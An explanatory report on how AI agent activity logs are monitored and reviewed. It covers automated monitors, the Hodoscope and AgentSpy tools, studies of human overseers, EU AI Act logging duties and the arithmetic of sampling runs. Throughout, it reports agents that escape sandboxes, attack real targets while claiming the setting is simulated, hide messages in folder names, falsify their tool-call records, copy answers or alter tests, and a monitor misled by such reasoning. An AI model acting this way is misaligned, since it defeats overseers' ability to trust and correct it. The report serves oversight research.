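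Auto mode had the opposite problem with the internal research model. Auto mode is instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity, and this run looked unusually similar to an ordinary exercise. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

Anthropic says that its newest live monitors, which it built to detect sandbox escapes, catch the behaviour reliably. It gives no percentages for them.

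The offline monitor's results are the most relevant to log review. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect on the internal research model's transcript, because the monitor had flagged that incident only when it could read the model's description of the harm it was causing.

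Removing the reasoning from every transcript would therefore fix one failure and cause another. An operator could instead run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raised a flag. That would probably have caught all three incidents, but it would also cost more and raise more false alarms. Anthropic doesn't report how often either version flags harmless runs.

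The monitor flagged 1% of the actions it read in the Mythos 5 run, or about 19 if it read all 1,881. Anthropic still concludes that it would probably have missed the incident, perhaps because the second filter would have dismissed the flags or because such a small number could be mistaken for the monitor's ordinary errors. But if the monitor rarely flags anything in a harmless run, 19 flags in one transcript should be enough reason for someone to read it.

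### The problem with hindsight

OpenAI and Anthropic built or revised several of these monitors after they knew what the agents had done. A company should learn from an incident, but an incident used to build or revise a monitor is a poor test of whether that monitor will catch the next one.

The OpenAI case shows how quickly agents' behaviour can change. In May, agents left notes for each other in files on the package store. After OpenAI rebuilt the store in July, the agents put their messages in folder names instead. A monitor built in June to search the files for notes would have performed perfectly on the May records but could have missed the July messages completely.

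There are also very few incidents to test on. A monitor that catches only 37% of such incidents would still catch all three of Anthropic's about one time in twenty. False alarms matter too, because a live monitor that wrongly stopped one run in a thousand would have stopped about 141 of the runs in Anthropic's first scan.

This objection applies less to some of Anthropic's results, because the company didn't design its cyber classifiers or auto mode for escapes from an evaluation. The offline monitor's failure is also more convincing than any of the successes, because the monitor missed the worst incident even though Anthropic tested it knowing what had happened and had reason to want it to work.

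A fairer test would run an unchanged monitor on an incident its designers haven't studied. OpenAI could do this now with the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic has published. Another good candidate is a July test by UK AISI in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated in that case too, the same rationale that misled Anthropic's offline monitor.

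### AI readers that accept the agent's account

Anthropic's monitor was given a fairly narrow task. The METR and Redwood investigators gave agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol a much more open one, working out what roughly 1,300 transcripts showed. Wijk and colleagues describe these AI readers as "often-unreliable". Because the readers so often favored the agent they were reading about, the investigators worry that the summaries were too charitable about the agents' deception, or made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

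The readers also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check it by hand, but short excerpts made little sense without a lot of context, so they had to trust much of it. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. Better instructions helped somewhat. Nobody had enough time to do the analysis by hand, but the investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

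Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that the AI readers' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The reading model was about as capable as the agents it studied, so matching an agent's ability isn't enough to make a monitor reliable. One difficulty was that a single reader could take in only a tiny fraction of the data.

Greenblatt also says the investigators didn't learn until their third visit that agents had falsified the records of some of their own tool calls. Once they knew about it, they found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. If it was equally common in the 285 or so transcripts they had at first, about 20 of those contained it, and neither the people nor the AI readers had noticed. The more complete data they received for the third visit probably helped, but cases were also much easier to find once the investigators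 knew what to look for.

The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack it had taken part in, where it accounted for about 5% of the agents. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed any. The same concern applies to a business that uses one model both to do the work and to check it.

### Searching for faults that nobody has named

In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University describe a small experiment that shows why a monitor may overlook a fault it can recognise. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair known software bugs, some agents had used the command `git log` to list a project's past changes and copied the official repair from them. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge an action of this kind. The model called it "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem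 only after they gave it a report describing this shortcut.

This is a single example, and the judge's first answer was understandable, since programmers routinely look at a project's history. But it suggests that asking a model whether anything is wrong can give a very different result from asking whether an agent copied the answer.

Hodoscope is a tool for finding such behaviour without describing it first. It doesn't decide whether an action is wrong, but chooses which actions a person should look at. It works on the assumption that misbehaviour is often distinctive, so that one group of runs contains a lot of it and other groups contain little or none. The groups might be different models doing the same tasks, or one model doing two kinds of task. The process has six steps:

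1. The software splits each transcript into single actions, such as one command and its result.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason. It leaves out details such as file and project names.
3. Another model embeds each summary, which means turning it into a long list of numbers so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
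4. The software reduces these lists to positions on a flat map, where each action is a dot and similar actions are close together.
5. For each group, it estimates how densely the actions fill each part of the map, and compares this with the other groups.
6. A person opens some of the dots in areas where one group stands out and decides whether the behaviour is innocent.

The comparison in step 5 is a subtraction:

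D(p) = f(p) − the average of the other groups' densities at p

where f(p) is the density of the chosen group's actions at point p on the map. Roughly speaking, if a new model has 6% of its actions in one small area and two older models have 1% and 3% there, the difference is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. The map shows areas with a large positive difference in red. Hodoscope can also produce a ranked list, which favours actions from these areas but spaces them out so that the reviewer doesn't keep reading near-copies of the same one.

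Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on more than 63,000 actions from three sets of coding tasks. For each set, they measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching a clear case of misbehaviour. The table gives the averages, along with results for reading in random order and for a version of the tool that doesn't compare groups.

| Task set | Groups compared | Fault | Hodoscope | Without comparison | Random order |
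|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 and other models | Copying missing code from the project's history | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks and on the original ones | Changing the tests or adding code to fool them | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder and four other models | Looking up repairs in the project's history | 3 | 4 | 29 |

The Commit0 fault was previously unknown, and the researchers found it in less than ten minutes of reading. After they reported it, the maintainers removed the project history and tested the models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. The other two faults were already known, and Hodoscope found them again without a description of them.

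These are good results, but comparing groups made a large difference in only one of the three tests. In the other two, reading actions from the most crowded parts of the map worked nearly as well. The measurement also assumes that the reviewer recognises misbehaviour on sight. The researchers did the reviewing themselves, and the new fault closely resembled the SWE-bench shortcut, so a less experienced reader might have overlooked the same commands.

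The faults were also fairly common. `git log` made up 2% of iQuest-Coder's actions, and cheating on ImpossibleBench made up about 1.1% of GPT-5's. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a fault in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster, and that comparing groups doesn't reveal a fault that is equally common in all of them. This method would be a poor way to find Anthropic's seven incident runs among 481 million. It seems better suited to OpenAI's July message board, where about 1,200 agents were creating folders whose names were messages. Runs from an evaluation without a message board would have been a useful comparison group.

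Hodoscope would almost certainly miss the Keller deletion. Its summary might read "Deleted one of two duplicate records, for merging customer data", the same as the summaries of the 1,199 correct merges, because the second step is designed to remove the details that distinguish this deletion. The shop could tell the model to keep any difference in birth dates, but that would require naming the fault in advance.

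The researchers also used Hodoscope's findings to instruct ordinary AI judges. They added six examples of cheating to a prompt that already told the judge to look for cheating, then set each judge's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of honest runs. GPT-4.1 caught 36% of the cheating runs without the examples and 44% with them, but the rate for GPT-5.4-mini with high reasoning fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made the model focus on particular kinds of cheating and rely less on its own judgement. A company that updates its monitor after every incident should therefore check that the monitor still finds older problems.

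A score of 86% is good for recognising a named fault, but the threshold would be far too loose for most operators. A company with a million runs a day would get about 50,000 false alarms.

### Why a good score isn't enough

In their paper on evaluating agents, Kirgis and colleagues make the general case for reading logs. Most benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, report only whether an agent passed or failed. The paper argues that this can mislead in three ways. The score may misrepresent the agent's ability, the ability may not carry over to real work, and a pass may hide dangerous behaviour along the way.

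Earlier research provides examples of all three. Some cybersecurity agents found the answers to their exercises in online blogs, which made them look more capable than they were. In one study of SWE-bench, the projects' maintainers would not have accepted about half of the passing solutions. In customer-service tests, agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

The paper's own case study uses τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers. Its pass^5 measure counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. The logs revealed errors by the simulated customers and ambiguities in the tasks, which had led the benchmark to understate the leading agents' performance on this measure by nearly 50%. Requiring five successes magnifies small faults in a test. If the simulated customer caused one attempt in ten to fail,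 a perfect agent would pass a task only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Reading the logs also made the agents look worse in some respects. It revealed kinds of failure that the scores had hidden, and the authors think these would probably be catastrophic in real use.

Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people should design better benchmarks instead. They reply that designers can't anticipate every shortcut, and that agents have already altered evaluation code and exploited scoring bugs in unforeseen ways. This reply is strong, and it applies equally to a business writing guardrails.

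An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same result as one that never considered it. OpenAI's o3 did something like the first when, in its reasoning, it considered underperforming on a test of its abilities before giving an honest answer. Most people would want to know which kind of agent they had, which counts against the objection that only results matter.

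The third objection is that log analysis introduces errors. The paper accepts that the methods are imperfect and doesn't claim that log analysis is sufficient on its own, but it argues that logs contain information that results can't provide, at much lower cost than running more evaluations. This is probably true, but it is the paper's weakest answer. The value of the information depends on the reader, and an AI reader that accepts an agent's excuses could leave a company more confident than before.

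The authors recommend that analysts decide what they want to establish before they start. This makes the work more disciplined, but it also directs analysts' attention to faults they have already named. The authors compiled their own list of problems through more open-ended reading, in which they studied hundreds of logs closely, grouped the oddities they found, and compared the groups with reports by other organisations.

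The UK AI Security Institute followed a similar order in its study of 6,390 transcripts. Staff first read a sample of failed attempts at ten exercises, looking for signs of software bugs or models performing below their ability. They noticed that some models refused outright and others gave up without refusing. The models that gave up declared the exercise impossible, asked the user for help or summarised their progress, and then stopped using their tools.

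The staff did this reading before they wrote any searches to measure how common the problems were. A keyword search then found that the refusal sentence used by the model with the most refusals also appeared in 10% of another model's transcripts. A count of tool calls showed that the first model had used the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt, often to submit a refusal. To measure how often models quietly gave up, the staff had a language model label individual comments. For three of the models, it found signs of giving up in 20% to 60% of the messages it checked.

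The language model that did this labelling read one comment at a time and had to choose from a fixed list of labels. It had no access to the tool calls or the reasoning, so it couldn't have detected an agent that wrote cheerful comments while doing damage. The institute ran the model on only a subset of the transcripts and treated its labels as accurate when presenting the results.

Reading a small sample of an agent's transcripts is likely to reveal common faults but not rare ones. If 30% of a model's transcripts contain refusals, someone who reads ten at random has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one.

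### What the transcript leaves out

Even a perfect reader can find only what the transcript contains, and a single command can start a program whose actions the transcript doesn't record. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a helper script that reads a user's private access keys and uploads them. The transcript would show only the command that ran the script, not the keys or the machine that received them. Some model providers also encrypt the reasoning they return, so the operator can see what the agent did but can't read its reasons.

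AgentSpy records each run from outside the agent. It puts the agent in an isolated environment and logs the network traffic and system calls of the agent and every program it starts. System calls are requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. AgentSpy then lists the commands, files and outside machines involved in each run.

The researchers tested this on 77 tasks, with three models attempting each task three times. They looked at tasks where all three attempts passed the ordinary tests. In 18% of these cases the agent did things unrelated to the task, in 7% it read the files used for grading, and in 17% it did not use the guidance that developers had supplied. None of this was visible in the test results, though a careful reader might have found some of it in the transcripts.

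AgentSpy checks system calls for security problems using fixed rules, such as one against reading private keys. It detected four of the five categories of attack that the researchers tried, with no false alarms in 50 runs. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean 12 false alarms a day at the furniture shop. An agent's reasoning can't change a fixed rule, but the rule only covers faults that someone has specified.

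The record can also help with unnamed faults, because it makes repeated runs easy to compare. In 92.2% of comparisons, runs of the same task were more similar to each other than to a set that included a run of another task. If a company's agent does the same job every night, a run that contacts a new machine or opens unfamiliar files should stand out. This won't help with a run that looks ordinary from outside. For the Keller deletion, AgentSpy would record the same kind of connection to the database server as on every other night, and it can't determine whether two customer records belong to the same woman.

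Outside recording would be most useful against agents that falsify their own transcripts. Some of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". A system-call log would list the program that actually ran, if the agent couldn't tamper with the recorder. During the July attack, two agents gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox, so they could have tampered with a recorder on that machine.

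## Studies of the people who oversee agents

Most monitors pass their doubtful cases to a person. Where there is no monitor, the only person likely to read the logs is whoever gave the agent its task. Nearly all the research on how these people behave is about software developers, who can at least run the agent's code to see whether it works. A clerk at the furniture shop can't check merged customer records this way.

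### What developers check and what they skip

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All three researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the interviewees, partly because developers at other firms were reluctant to discuss confidential work. Most were heavy users, and 12 used agents every day. The interviewers asked what each person did before, during and after a run, and sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight:

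- **A priori control** means setting limits and standing instructions in advance, such as a list of things the agent may never delete.
- **Co-planning** means working out a plan with the agent and cutting the job into small pieces.
- **Real-time monitoring** means watching the agent work and stopping it if necessary.
- **Post hoc review** means checking and correcting the result.

Most of the oversight the developers described happened before or after the run. They rarely watched an agent live, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. Those who did look tended to skim, or noticed only that a run was taking unusually long. This was reasonable for the tasks they set, because an agent working on production software typically finished within a minute, but it would be much less reasonable with the newer models that work for days.

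How carefully the developers reviewed the result depended on what it was for. One developer read and approved every line of code in serious work, because colleagues would rely on him to know what it did. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

The developers also used four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries for anything odd. They also trusted the agent when they lacked expertise, for example in an unfamiliar programming language.

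None of these shortcuts involves reading the activity log closely. A plan describes what the agent intended, and tests check only the finished product. "I don't care what it does in between," one developer said. At the furniture shop, the agent's plan would have looked fine, but the agent deleted Mrs Keller's record while carrying it out.

Seventeen interviews can reveal a habit but not how common it is.

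### How often people approve, interrupt and log

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a much larger set of usage records. In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in, so they aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

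That may be right, but interruptions could also rise while users pay less attention. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has little need to interrupt. Once they stop approving actions, interrupting becomes the main way to correct the agent mid-run. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could also raise the interruption rate. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These figures don't show whether anyone read a transcript afterwards.

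People also seem to supervise complicated work less. Among requests from customers' own software, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Claude made these estimates and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The 97% approval rate proves little by itself, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The higher rejection rate for plans is more informative, because it suggests that people exercise judgement when they have a whole proposal to consider.

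There seems to be no independent survey of how many organisations keep their agents' activity logs, how many read them, or whom they make responsible for reading them. The closest is *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), for which researchers at two American universities surveyed 203 individual developers in August and September 2026.

| What developers said they do | Share |
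|---|---|
| Require approval or a warning before risky actions | 63% |
| Watch the agent's output and step in when needed | 57% |
| Inspect a line-by-line comparison of the code before and after | 56% |
| Restrict the agent's access | 53% |
| Have another developer review the agent's code | 21% |
| Log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |
| Have another AI tool review the agent's code | 12% |

The 20% includes people who keep a log without reading it, so the share who read one may be much smaller. But some employers may log agents' actions centrally without involving the developer. The sample isn't representative. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, careless and suspicious ones.

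Surprisingly, developers who reviewed code carefully weren't noticeably more careful about their agents' actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. A command that reads a password file may leave no trace in the code, so a company can't assume that good code review covers what its agents do. Some developers want better records. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, one wrote "a persistent, reviewable action log".

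### Long watches and reliable machines

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, gives two reasons to expect that even reviewers who are willing to read the logs will miss problems. One is that attention declines when people spend a long time watching for a rare event. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on, and Anthropic has tested the effect on a larger scale.

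Its experiment used 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

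Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to replace manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own code at risk. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been hasty from the start. But about 83% missed the command even early in a session, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure. Willison, an independent developer, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but he notes that the automatic check still missed 11% of cases.

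Suppose the furniture shop made a clerk approve all 1,200 merges one by one. On average, the Keller pair would come up after about 600 prompts. If the clerk did as well as the testers did after 50 prompts, the clerk would have a one in twenty chance of saving the record. The real chance would probably be lower, because two different birth dates are harder to notice than an obviously dangerous command.

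Studies have also found that people check a machine less when it has been reliable. A 2010 review of this research, summarised in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), explains that people give less attention to whatever a machine is already handling.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks because of a visible fault in two, and passed them despite a silent fault in the other two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they resolved 28 of 71 silent faults (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the silent fault unresolved, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

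A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent fault came before or after the visible one, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

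Advanced Python programmers resolved 57% of the silent faults and beginners 17%, but experience with agents made no measurable difference. People who caught a fault spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it, and more of that time without typing. A manager who judged reviewers by their clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward the wrong ones. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice may explain part of the improvement.

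These findings only partly apply to log review. A person reading stored logs isn't waiting to get on with another task, and can take a break, reread a passage or pass it to a colleague. An employer can also keep the batches short. But two-thirds of the tasks in this experiment contained a fault, while a company's logs might contain one bad run in 100,000. People seem likely to lose attention to a reliable machine at least as badly there, because almost every run they read is harmless. None of these experiments followed people whose regular job is to review agents' logs.

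The closest evidence on reading logs comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants could read the agent's steps and summaries and look at its screenshots. They still got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

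The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster, but their accuracy barely improved, and those who missed an error were more confident in the agent than before. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often pointed to the agent's reasonable process, much as Anthropic's offline monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning. A list of assumptions might still have helped with the Keller deletion, because it would have included the assumption that one of the birth dates was a typing error.

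### Neglect or good sense?

Dhanorkar and colleagues call the developers' shortcuts "necessary adaptations" rather than laziness. Many users seem to want selective oversight. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two others preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

The economic case for reading less is strong when failures are rare. Reading every transcript pays for itself only if

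p × c × H > cost of reading one transcript

where p is the share of runs that go badly wrong, c is the chance that the reader recognises the problem, and H is the loss that catching it would prevent. Suppose that reading takes ten minutes of a clerk's time, worth $5, and that the clerk recognises 39% of faults, like the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*. If one run in 100,000 goes wrong, H has to be about $1.3 million. If one in 1,000 does, it has to be about $13,000. Few furniture shops have that much to lose from a bad merge.

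But this argument holds only if people know how often their agents fail. Their own counts, like a monitor's, leave out the failures they miss. Someone who catches 39% of silent faults will think such faults are less than half as common as they are, and so will see less reason to read the logs. The premise that agents mostly succeed is also questionable. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44% of the agents' code survived into the final version, although developers discard code for many reasons besides faults.

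People may also be worse at matching their checks to the stakes than they believe. The 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they checked important work more closely. But in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for how much each person used agents. These are self-reports from a single point in time, so they can't establish causes, but they are some evidence against the view that people read less only where it is safe.

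*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) objects that, over the longer term, "oversight degrades the overseer". People who only supervise lose the skills they need to supervise well, especially for rare events. One of Dissanayake's interviewees said her coding skills were "getting rusty" because she generated everything with AI. If this is common, c in the formula falls over time, and reading looks even less worthwhile as the reader becomes less able to notice problems.

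On balance, it is sensible not to read every log, but a company that reads none has no good way to estimate p. A specific warning changes the calculation because p is no longer tiny. OpenAI's on-call staff had such a warning on 27 June when they let the evaluation continue.

If there is no warning, even a small business has time to read a random sample of its runs. Reading two of the furniture shop's 200 daily runs would take 20 minutes a day and cover 730 transcripts a year. A reader who recognised every fault would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a fault that affected one run in 243. A reader who recognised only 39% of faults would have the same chance if the fault affected about one run in 95.

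## What laws and company plans require of log review

Before a clerk can usefully read two of the furniture shop's runs a day, someone has to know which agents the shop has and where their logs are. The clerk also needs to know who to call about a bad merge, and whether that person may switch the agent off. Laws and company plans cover some of these arrangements. The European Union's rules are unusually detailed, but most don't apply yet, and they are stricter about keeping logs than about reading them.

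### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives separate duties to providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use one. Its rules on logs cover only high-risk systems. Some of these are built into regulated products, and the others are used in fields the Act lists, which include employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

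*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to build high-risk AI systems that can record events automatically. These records must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but they need not include a model's reasoning. *Article 19*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A company could meet both requirements without ever reviewing its logs.

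The European Commission's *Article 14* requires systems to be designed so that overseers can notice anomalies, override the output and stop the system. *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the competence, training, authority and support for the job, and to monitor the system in use. *Article 72* requires providers to analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and *Article 73* covers reports of serious incidents.

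| Provision | Who must act | Record | Reader | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | The system must be able to log events | None | None |
| Article 14 | Provider | None | The design must let people monitor it | The design must let people override and stop it |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep logs for at least six months | None | None |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Keep logs for at least six months | Named people must monitor the system | Suspend use and inform others if it may present a risk |
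| Article 72 | Provider | Collect and document performance data | Analyse the data | None directly |
| Article 73 | Provider | None | None | Report, investigate and correct serious incidents |

Articles 26 and 72 come closest to requiring someone to read logs, but neither specifies what share of runs to review or how often. A deployer might try to meet the monitoring duty with a chart of error rates, which would miss the Keller deletion. The deployer's monitoring has to follow the provider's instructions for use, so much will depend on those instructions. The Commission also has to publish guidance for providers, with a template for their monitoring plans, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

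A provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, but 10 days after a death and two days for widespread infringements and some other grave cases. Each period starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the same rule had applied to Anthropic's evaluations, the record of the January break-in could have stayed in storage for seven months without starting the reporting period. A company that reads very few of its logs can therefore overlook an incident without missing a reporting deadline, though it might still breach its duty to monitor.

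After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule makes sense for agents too, because a company that rushes to repair a server may destroy the evidence of how an agent got into it.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems start to apply on 2 December 2027 in the listed fields and on 2 August 2028 in regulated products. The original date for the listed fields was 2 August 2026. The amending law changed the timetable but not the deployer's duties, which have the same wording in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended text.

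Sources differ on when the duty to report incidents starts. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, gives the two later dates. The bank is probably right in practice, because the duty covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk also start on the later dates.

The furniture shop's agent almost certainly isn't high-risk, because merging customer records isn't in any of these fields. But under Article 25, a business that changes a general system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk counts as its provider. If the shop modified the agent to screen job applicants, it might accidentally take on a provider's duties, including meeting the logging requirements and writing a monitoring plan.

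These articles also do not fit the training and evaluation runs at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the best-documented failures occurred. The two companies' models may fall under separate rules for general-purpose AI. According to Latvijas Banka, the Commission has a different incident-reporting template for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

American guidance is at an earlier stage. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the research on monitoring AI systems in use. The result was Rao, Keller and colleagues' *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (2026), which sorts monitoring into categories and describes gaps and open questions. It does not require companies to keep records, have someone read them, or respond to what they find. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance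 on how to monitor, but the paper does not offer a standard method that a business could copy.

### An inventory and a usable record

A review starts with a list of every agent the organisation runs. The list should give each agent's owner, what it can change, where its logs are and who can stop it. Without it, the total number of runs is unknown, so nobody can calculate what share of them was reviewed. Anthropic's first scan missed the January incident for essentially this reason, because it left out a whole set of runs. The AI Act has a partial equivalent for public authorities, which may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. Private deployers don't have this duty.

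The list has to include agents that staff start for themselves. Anthropic says it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. This is better than asking people to register their agents, because someone who doesn't realise an agent is unmonitored won't think to report it.

In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) recommend logging every reasoning step, tool call and result in a searchable form, indexed by task, date and outcome. The index is useful because a wrong decision at step 7 of a run may not cause visible trouble until step 50. An investigator then has to work backwards from the trouble, and Huo and colleagues report that even the best models are only modestly accurate at finding the step where a run went wrong.

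The organisation should also record what its own people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary system logs, which record inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, aren't enough where people and AI systems share high-risk work. Many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible, or from oversight that nobody carried out. There is no public record, for example, of what OpenAI's staff did after noticing the agents' message board in May. A short note for each alert, recording who read it, what they decided and why, would make it much easier to investigate how staff responded.

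The AI Act requires logs to identify the people who verified each result, but only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd.

A company deciding how long to keep logs has to balance its ability to investigate against privacy. Huo and colleagues suggest keeping them for at least as long as the agent's rollout lasts, which may be too short for a fault that goes unnoticed at first. The Act's six-month minimum would cover a complaint in the sixth week, but it applies only to logs under the company's control, and data-protection law can override it. A deployer whose supplier holds the transcripts may have no logs to keep, so it should settle access in the contract before the agent starts work.

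The shop would also need to keep its backups for as long as its logs. Otherwise it might find out how it lost Mrs Keller's record but be unable to restore it.

Privacy also affects who can read which logs. OpenAI limits human readers to sessions that its monitor has flagged, which protects most employees but prevents people from finding what the monitor misses. Reading sessions at random can uncover some of those problems, but it intrudes on employees whose sessions were not flagged. The shop could reduce the intrusion by replacing names with codes before a clerk reads a run, but it would have to keep the birth dates, or at least mark where they differ, because simply removing them would hide the mistake.

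### How many runs to read

Random reading has a simple cost. If a fault affects a share p of all runs, each run chosen at random has a 1 − p chance of being free of it. The chance that n such runs include at least one with the fault is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For this to reach 95%, the chance of missing the fault every time has to fall to 5%, which gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. If a fault occurs in one run in 1,000, a reviewer therefore needs about 3,000 random runs for a 95% chance of including at least one with the fault. The last row of the table uses the rate from Anthropic's first scan, where six of 141,006 runs contained a break-in.

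| How often the fault occurs | Random runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Reading time at ten minutes a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 20 | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1 run in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 6 runs in 141,006 | About 70,400 | 11,700 hours |

At ten minutes a run, one person could find the first of these faults in just over a working day. Finding the last would mean reviewing 70,400 runs, which would take about six and a half years at 1,800 hours a year. The furniture shop's agents take 352 days to produce that many runs. A transcript of a thousand actions would also take far longer than ten minutes to review.

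These figures assume that the reader recognises the fault every time. A reader who recognises only 39% of faults, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did, would need to read about 7,700 runs to find the one-in-1,000 fault.

The figure of 70,400 applies to a continuing stream of runs with the same rate of break-ins. The original archive has exactly six bad runs, and someone who reads a share f of it has a chance of about (1 − f)⁶ of missing all six. They would have to read 39% of the archive, or about 55,000 transcripts, to reduce that chance to 5%.

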